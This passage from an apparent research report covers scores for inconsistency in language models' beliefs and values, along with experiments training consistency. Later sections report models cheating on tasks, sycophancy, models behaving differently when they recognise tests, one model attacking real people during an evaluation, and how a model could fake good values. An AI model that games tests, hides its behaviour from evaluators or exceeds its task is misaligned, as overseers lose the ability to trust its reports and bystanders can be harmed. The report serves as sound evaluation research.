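The same argument works with the divergences that match other proper scoring rules. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to rules that aren't sums of the errors on separate events.

The theorem implies that consistency and accuracy don't conflict at the optimum, but it guarantees an improvement only for a move to the nearest coherent answers. A penalty for inconsistency can also push a model towards other coherent answers, such as those in the table's last column, which are worse than the original forecast if both events happen.

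### Correcting answers without training

We can also correct the model's answers afterwards without changing the model itself. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper did this in 2025, after observing that bettors and traders could exploit models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences.

Dragonevskiy moved an untrained model's probabilities for 412 factual claims to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made up of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs made up of two wordings of the same claim. The fall doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy depends only on whether each probability is on the right side of 50%. If a model gives a true claim a probability of 60% in one wording and 10% in another, averaging them to 35% lowers the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.845 but makes both answers wrong.

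Such corrections also need all the related answers at once, but a user usually asks for only one. Training would build the consistency into the model itself.

### Four small models before training

Dragonevskiy ran five experiments in 2026 and set pass marks for the main tests in advance. The first experiment tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and another small model, SmolLM3. The questions covered real facts and invented situations, in Russian and English.

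Dragonevskiy had decided to drop the project if every model's median arbitrage profit was below 0.05. Every median was, and Dragonevskiy accepted that verdict for the score as defined. But a breakdown made afterwards showed large inconsistencies that the medians had hidden:

| Arbitrage profit | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median over the main patterns | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
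| Claim and negation, Russian yes/no format (median) | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Claim and negation, English true/false format (median) | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Same claim in both formats (mean) | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

The largest possible profit on a claim and its negation is 0.5, which a bettor can make when the model gives both 100% or both 0%. In the Russian format, the bettor's profit against the smallest model was close to this limit. The 7B model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but the median profit against it was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers.

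### Training against an exact bettor

In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5B model to answer factual yes/no questions. Four runs used only this training, and four others added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could make by betting on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats.

The penalty reduced inconsistency as intended. On new claims, the median profit from negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the group without the penalty and 0.237 for the untrained model. But average accuracy on questions that required chaining comparisons was 70.4%, compared with 95.0% without the penalty.

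The runs behind that average differed widely. One was as accurate as the runs without a penalty, while two fell to chance on the chained questions. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5. In the other, its answers were extreme and agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. A model that gives a false claim 100% and its negation 0% in every format has no inconsistency for a bettor to exploit.

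The third experiment added a calibration term, which penalised the squared error on claims in the bets whose truth was known. It also lowered λ from 1 to 0.3 and kept the version of the model that did best on a separate set of questions. Each trained group had ten runs:

| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts, bettor and calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation, median profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
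| Same claim in two formats, mean profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, mean profit (not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs with the bettor met the standard for stability, exactly the number required. The gap between formats shrank from about 19 percentage points to 8.

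Dragonevskiy credits the calibration term with preventing the collapse, but choosing the best version may also have helped, since it would rule out any version that had lost its accuracy. Lowering λ was not essential, because four further runs with λ at its original value and both other changes in place also stayed accurate.

A later comparison removed the bettor and kept the calibration term. The median profit from negations was 0.118, so the calibration term accounts for part of the improvement on negations. It did not improve agreement between formats, where the profit was 0.137, so the earlier improvement in that agreement came from the bettor.

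Training on facts alone made the answers about transitivity more than five times as exploitable, and adding the bettor prevented this. This result goes against Dragonevskiy's prediction that training on pairs of claims would not carry over to rules about three, although all the scores are small. In the second experiment, scores on the rule for "and", which also involves three claims, improved no more than chance could explain.

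### A learned bettor and a larger model

An exact bettor needs a list of how claims are related, and nobody can write that list in advance for ordinary text. So in the fourth experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to choose between four genuine bets and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network's only inputs were the prices and surface features such as negation words and shared vocabulary. Training raised the share of its stake placed on genuine bets from about 50% to 75%.

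The model trained against this bettor was about as consistent as the models trained against the exact bettor. But it answered only 73.5% of the chained comparisons correctly, about the same as before any training. Picking four good bets out of eight, with negation words as clues, is also much easier than finding contradictions in free text.

The same experiment applied the earlier training method to the 7B model. The profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but in one of the four runs accuracy on facts fell to 51%. Four later runs with a smaller λ or a stronger calibration term avoided such collapses, but four runs are too few to be sure that these changes prevent them.

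All of these results come from models of at most 7 billion parameters, trained on short claims generated from templates, using a method that adds a small set of new weights. They may not carry over to much larger models or to ordinary conversation.

### Low scores from near-certain answers

The fifth experiment checked whether the low medians of the larger untrained models reflected good judgment. Dragonevskiy measured how far each probability was from 50%, on a scale where 50% scores 0 and complete certainty scores 1. The 1.5B model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The 7B model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question, and even its tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, or about 95% to 99% sure.

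A median profit of 0.48 on river lengths is possible only if the model gives near-certain answers that contradict each other, so it was certain even of things it didn't know. Near-certain answers, true or false, easily satisfy most of the other rules in the test, so the model's low overall median is weak evidence that larger models have more coherent beliefs. SmolLM3 behaved more sensibly, as it was much more certain about real facts than about invented ones.

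### Wordings that training did not cover

A model could lower its score just by learning the exact phrases used in training. To test this, Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and then replaced the Russian for "it is not the case that" with "it is false that". The median profit was practically zero with the familiar phrase. With the new phrase it was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on facts, so most, but not all, of the consistency carried over.

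The median again understates the inconsistency. The trained Phi model had a median profit of zero across all pairs of a claim and its negation, but a mean of 0.076, so its answers were still badly inconsistent on a minority of pairs.

Consistency spread less with preferences. Liu and colleagues changed the training data instead of adding a penalty. They took human comparisons of summaries, reversed 10% at random to simulate mistakes, and ranked the summaries by wins minus losses. They then generated new comparisons that all followed this ranking and trained Llama 3 8B on them.

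| Training data | Five-option samples without a cycle | Same choice when the order is swapped | Opposite choice when the question is negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons with mistakes | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Comparisons that follow the ranking | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| The same, plus negated questions | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

For example, the model should reverse its choice when asked which summary is worse. The first two sets of training data didn't improve this consistency, but training on negated questions did. The ranked data contained about twice as many comparisons as the original data, so some of the smaller gain in transitivity may come from the extra comparisons.

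### Learning to ignore a user's opinion

Consistency training can also target sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user suggested a wrong one. A second method trained the model's internal activations, instead of its words, to match across the two prompts.

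Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally in Google models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without making them worse at ordinary questions. The method that matches words worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

This training treats the answer to the plain question as correct and moves only the other answer toward it, so the model can't become consistent by shifting both to an uninformative 50%. But the method depends on the plain answer being good.

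Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open-weight models to misbehave, then applied seven consistency methods, including both of Irpan and colleagues'. In models that cheated on tasks, matching activations cut the rate of cheating by 55 percentage points and matching words cut it by 49. In sycophantic models, matching activations raised sycophancy by 19 points and matching words raised it by 10, although the 10-point increase could be due to chance.

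Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier study to their starting models, which were already sycophantic, often even when answering plain questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because their example of a plain question is a calculation with no opinion to agree with.

Training models on one of their own answers to each question, without checking for agreement, also reduced cheating in 70% of runs, so not all of the benefit came from consistency. After consistency training, the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs.

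### When a better score means less

Accuracy and consistency don't reliably improve together. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak and colleagues trained a forecasting model on correct outcomes, with no penalty for inconsistency. Its answers became more consistent overall, though not for negations. When Dragonevskiy trained models on facts alone, they became more accurate but less consistent.

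More consistent models tended to be more accurate in Paleka and colleagues' tests, but Dragonevskiy's second experiment shows that penalizing inconsistency can remove this link. The group trained to be consistent was less accurate on average than the other group. When training directly rewards a low inconsistency score, a model can achieve one without knowing more.

Pres and colleagues anticipate this and recommend training for helpfulness as well as consistency, or limiting how much consistency training can change the model. They defend the approach mainly by arguing that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing the right answer, so language models can do much of the checking. That is a good reason to use consistency as one signal among several, but it doesn't show which answer should change when two disagree.

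*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its description of its own behaviour predicts what it does, and makes explicit the choice between changing the behaviour and changing the description. If the model states a rule about refusing requests and then complies with a request that the rule forbids, training can either make the model refuse the request or relax the rule to allow it. Either change makes the description accurate and gives an equally high consistency score.

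## Judging which scores could serve as alignment metrics

To use an inconsistency score as an alignment metric, we need to know how well it measures inconsistency and whether inconsistency is evidence about a model's safety. On the first point, every score has some weakness:

| Score | Answers needed | Does zero mean consistent? | Graded? | Cost | Noise and signalling | Locates the fault? | Evidence on language models |
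|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | a probability for each event | yes, for those events | yes | linear program, exponential in the worst case | both raise it | the worst fault only | 15 models on stock returns; others on small groups of questions |
| Circular triads | one choice per pair | only if the model compared every pair | yes, but one choice can change many triads | very low | random mistakes create circles | yes, lists the triads | under 1% of triads for the largest models in one study |
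| Distance to a mixture of rankings | repeated choices per pair | yes, but coin flips also score zero | yes | linear program with an unknown per ranking | allows for changing rankings | gives a broken inequality | few violations in ten Llama models |
| 1 minus Afriat's index | purchases on several budgets | yes, if prices are random | yes | low | mistakes raise it | gives the cycle of purchases | GPT-3.5 close to zero |
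| HodgeRank's cyclic part | strength of each preference | yes, but orderly choosers can score above zero | yes | low | noise raises it | yes, shows the misfit of each choice | none |
| Contextual fraction | many joint answers to overlapping groups of questions | yes | yes | linear program with an unknown per assignment | signalling raises it | gives a broken inequality | none on beliefs with fixed meanings |
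| Contextuality-by-Default excess | the same | zero or less means no conflict beyond signalling | yes | simple formula for pairs in a ring | allows for signalling, not for chance | no | BERT's word choices and five models' pronouns |
| Cohomological obstruction | which combinations of answers occur | no | no | linear equations | one stray answer can make it zero | shows which combination can't extend | none on stated beliefs |
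| Consistency radius | answers in each context and alone | no | yes | very low | signalling is what it measures | yes, shows the context | none on stated beliefs |

The arbitrage profit is the best candidate for beliefs. A score of zero means the beliefs are consistent, small changes in the answers cause only small changes in the score, and the winning bets show where the worst inconsistency is. The contextual fraction has similar strengths in theory, but it needs far more data, and studies so far have applied it to unsuitable questions. The scores that are easier to compute either miss some conflicts or count harmless variation as inconsistency.

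Afriat's index has the most favorable result in the table. Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. The average index was above 0.997 in all four tasks, higher than people score in similar experiments. But each task had only two goods and fairly few budgets, so a harder test could well reveal more violations.

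### One circle, different scores

The three-option example shows how much the choice of score matters. Here are its results for the strong circle, the weak circle and a model that flips a coin for every pair:

| Score | Strong circle, q = 0.9 | Weak circle, q = 0.6 | Coin flips, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.233 | 0 | 0 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Contextual fraction | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
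| Binary KL divergence | 0.604 | 0 | 0 |
| Circular triads in the majority choices | 1 | 1 | no majority |
| Chance that one round of answers forms a circle | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Answers to drop to leave a ranking, out of 60 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| Squared size of HodgeRank's cyclic part | 14.5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Cohomological obstruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency radius | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores disagree mostly because they define consistency differently. The first four don't penalize any mixture of rankings, the majority count penalizes departures from a single ranking, and the number of answers to drop also counts scatter as inconsistency.

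The scores in the first three rows measure the same inconsistency and differ only in how they add it up. The arbitrage profit is the amount by which one of the strong circle's probabilities exceeds 2/3. The Manhattan distance is the sum of this excess over all three probabilities, as is the contextual fraction in this example. The last two scores do not detect the circle, for reasons given in the section on cohomology.

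One circular triad with an arbitrage profit of zero means either that the model has no settled order or that it switches between rankings. A tester can find out which by asking about all three pairs under the same wording, then repeating this with other wordings. If the three answers under each wording nearly always fit a ranking, the model is switching rankings between wordings. If they form a circle about 28% of the time, its answers to the three pairs are probably independent.

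### Coherent answers can be wrong, and incoherent ones calibrated

Coherence doesn't make a model's beliefs or values good. Andrews writes that in a model that passes every test, "both could be terrible".

Incoherence is not a reliable measure of miscalibration, the mismatch between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Kato (2026) gives two counterexamples in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*.

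The first is a model whose answers are always consistent with each other but unrelated to what actually happens, like the forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%.

The second is a model whose answers to each question are calibrated but inconsistent with each other. Suppose half of all days are wet. The model correctly gives rain a probability of 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days. When asked separately for the probability of no rain, it always says 50%, which also matches the frequency. Its two answers add up to 150% on wet days and 50% on dry days, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.25 every day.

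If a model's probabilities are calibrated, they must also be coherent on average. So if its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 119% on average, its answers to at least one of the two questions are miscalibrated, and we know this without any weather records.

### How much miscalibration we can prove without outcomes

Kato also calculates the smallest calibration error that is compatible with a model's answers. In this example, each row describes a quarter of all days:

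| Chance of rain | Chance of no rain | Sum | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 50% | 150% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 0.125 |
| 100% | 25% | 125% | 0.125 |

The average answers are 50% and 50%, so the averages don't prove any calibration error. The model's calibration error is smallest if it rains exactly when the model gives rain a 100% chance. Its answers about rain are then perfect, and its 50% answers about no rain are also calibrated. But every day when it gives no rain a 75% chance is dry, and every day when it gives no rain a 25% chance is wet. Those answers are off by 0.25 on half of all days, so the average error is 1/8 for the question about no rain and 1/16 across both questions.

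No other pattern of weather gives a smaller error. Kato proves this with a bettor who must set the stake on each question based only on the answer to that question, yet can still guarantee an average profit of 1/16.

The average arbitrage profit in the table is 3/16, three times as much. It is a valid lower bound only on the error under a stricter kind of calibration, which compares frequencies for each pair of answers instead of each answer alone. An auditor therefore couldn't justify reporting 3/16 as ordinary calibration error.

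The bound also doesn't show which question's answers are miscalibrated. For either question, some pattern of weather would make its answers calibrated and leave all the error in the answers to the other.

The exact bound is also unstable. In the second counterexample, suppose the model gives "no rain" a probability of 49.9% on dry days and 50.1% on wet ones, instead of 50% every day. The bound jumps from 0 to just over 0.25, because the model now gives 49.9% only on days when it also gives rain a probability of 0, and no frequency of rain on those days can match both answers. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest percent returns the bound to 0. Kato avoids such jumps by allowing the bettor's stakes to change only gradually with the model's answer. The resulting bound is lower, but it is above zero whenever the exact one is.

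Kato then tested four predictors on sorting news stories into four topics and encyclopaedia entries into 14. One was Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, and another was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight language model. The predictors chose a topic for each item and also gave two separate probabilities for every topic, one that the item belonged to it and one that it didn't.

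Seven of the eight combinations of predictor and data set advanced to the main test, which Kato had preregistered. All seven produced a certificate, a lower bound on the average calibration error that allows for chance. The certificates ranged from 0.029 for Jev on news to 0.194 for Qwen on encyclopaedia entries, which means Qwen's probabilities for those entries were off by at least 19 percentage points on average. The certificates were about half to nine tenths as large as the estimates of calibration error that used the correct labels.

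This result is useful to anyone who has to monitor a model before outcomes are known. A simpler bettor with fixed stakes, which tests only whether the average answers are coherent, came within 0.01 of the main method on all seven. A tester could therefore start by averaging the answers to each question and checking whether the averages are coherent. A certificate of zero would mean only that the test had found no incoherence.

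### Whether inconsistency matters for safety

Values can't be checked against a record of outcomes the way weather forecasts can, so a consistency score has to be justified by what consistency makes possible. *Incoherent Values?* argues that we can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are reasonable and coherent. If its choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in another, an audit has no stable set of values to examine, and a good result may not hold in situations the audit didn't cover.

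How well one choice predicts another varies a lot between models. Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, used 43,960 chat questions that each let models express two competing values, such as legal justice and sharing experience. For each model, a Bradley–Terry ranking of 3,302 values predicted which of the two would win on questions not used to fit it. The ranking was right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%.

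GPT-4o scored 63.9%, although fitted utilities had predicted 92.0% of its majority choices in Mazeika and colleagues' study. A high score on forced choices between short statements may therefore not carry over to ordinary requests. The lower figure doesn't prove that GPT-4o's values are incoherent, because each value appeared in only about 27 questions on average and an automatic grader had to judge how strongly each reply expressed it.

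In longer conversations with four of the models, the rankings still predicted better than chance which value would win. They were much less useful for predicting refusals. When Tim reworded borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values, it generally didn't change whether the model refused. Refusals may follow something closer to fixed rules, in which case we could learn little about refusals from a score for the consistency of a model's values.

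Inconsistency also matters because people can exploit it, even without placing bets. Someone who wants help with a crime can keep rewording the request and needs only one version to work.

Not every inconsistency is a safety problem. Some answers should depend on context, as when a word needs different translations in different passages. A model may also be coherent within each role it plays but express different values between roles. A company that always deploys it in one role has little reason to care about the others, but most chat users can change the role, so these differences affect which values they encounter. And a model that has no preference between two options can fail a test that forces it to choose, even if it has no harmful preferences.

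The most serious objection is that a coherent model with bad goals is more dangerous than an incoherent one. A model that helps to conceal a fraud in all 20 wordings of a request is perfectly consistent, but it is much worse than an inconsistent model that helps in only one.

Low inconsistency can be a good or bad sign for safety. It makes an audit's findings more likely to hold in other contexts, which is reassuring if the audit found good values and alarming if it found bad ones. Readers therefore can't tell what a consistency score implies for safety unless the developer also reports what the model's values are.

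### Incoherence as variance in errors

The danger of coherent bad goals is the starting point of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether advanced models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically, and they use "incoherence" for the second kind of failure. They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

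Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The score is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if almost all of the error comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. In larger Qwen models, this share was lower on easy questions and tended to be higher on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the share. They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than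 the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

Part of the trend with size could arise because larger models answer more accurately. Suppose a model gets a yes/no question wrong with probability e, and we measure squared error. Its average error is e, of which e² is bias and e(1 − e) is variance, so its score, the share from variance, is 1 − e. A model that is always wrong scores 0, and one that is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.9. On questions that a small model nearly always gets wrong, any improvement therefore raises the score. Accuracy can't explain the whole result for reasoning length, because when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same questions, accuracy was similar but the longer attempts had more variance.

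This score measures something very different from global inconsistency, because it needs a correct answer and is computed one question at a time. If we treat A, B, C as the correct ranking in the three-option example and use squared error, variance accounts for 0.25 of the error for the strong circle and 0.51 for the weak one. It accounts for none of the error for a perfect circle, where the model makes the same contradictory choices every time. Yet the arbitrage profit is highest for the perfect circle and lowest for the weak one.

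The problems that the two scores measure also need different fixes. Averaging more samples removes variance but not circular preferences. So even if long reasoning makes errors more erratic, as one finding suggests, it doesn't necessarily make beliefs or preferences less consistent with each other. In the ladder study, reasoning usually improved consistency. These results come from models released in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

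### Behaviour in tests and in use

All of these scores come from tests, and models often recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. By March 2026, test awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings for several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

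Telling a model that a task is part of a benchmark can greatly change how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the situation was part of a benchmark. That line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

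*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. A model's guess about what the tester wants may therefore affect its behavior more than whether it suspects a test.

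Faking could affect tests of beliefs and tests of values differently. To fake coherent probabilities across separate sessions, a model would have to choose numbers that fit answers it can't see. It could answer 50% to everything or reason more carefully than usual, but making up plausible numbers wouldn't be enough. Faking good values is easier, because the model only has to give each question the answer most people would approve of. Those answers could form a perfectly consistent ranking that has little influence on what the model does in use.

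A model's actions can also differ from its statements outside consistency tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A consistency score based only on stated beliefs would not detect this conflict.

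Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it suspected a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and a judge linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

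cheema uses "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. We can measure this with the scores in this report by treating "looks like a test" and "looks like ordinary use" as two contexts for the same question. Fable 5.2's cheating rates of 34% and 7% have a contextual fraction of 0.27, and Fable 5.1's rates of 57% and 53% have one of 0.04. To make the second context realistic, testers could borrow from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper published by OpenAI, which starts from real conversations with identifying details removed.

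### Choosing a score and reporting it

For beliefs, the tester should build events from cells that don't overlap and ask about each event in a separate session. The tester should then compute the arbitrage profit and the share of small groups of questions that contain a fault. With many items, the tester can also check whether the average answers are coherent, since incoherent averages are the simplest evidence of miscalibration. The tester still needs some questions with known answers to catch a model that is coherent but wrong.

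When testing values, the tester should include some options that the model values about equally, since nearly any model can rank a kayak above an asteroid strike. The tester should present each pair in both orders and in several wordings, then report the share of triads with clear preferences that are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and the distance from the model's choices to the nearest mixture of rankings. When there are too many pairs to compare them all, HodgeRank can separate local circles from longer ones. The report must also describe the values themselves, whatever the result.

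When contexts overlap, the first step is to counterbalance the question order and measure the signalling that remains. If there is almost none, the contextual fraction is the better score. Otherwise, the tester can use Contextuality-by-Default. Both scores are worth computing only for questions whose meaning doesn't depend on the other questions in the prompt. If there are too many assignments to list, a non-zero cohomological obstruction can still prove a conflict.

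A published score should come with:

- the questions, the relations the tester assumed among them, and the reasons for treating different wordings as equivalent
- the model version, role, interface, temperature and reasoning setting, and which questions shared a session
- the number of answers per question and the number of wordings
- the formula, including any limit on bets, and the size of the question set
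- the scores of a coherent but equally noisy responder, of coin flips, and of a model that always answers 50%
- the average and the worst cases as well as the median
- accuracy or calibration on questions with known answers
- the difference between test-like and realistic versions of the same questions
- whether developers trained the model on this score, and if so, its results on relations that training didn't cover
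- the raw answers, so that others can calculate a different score
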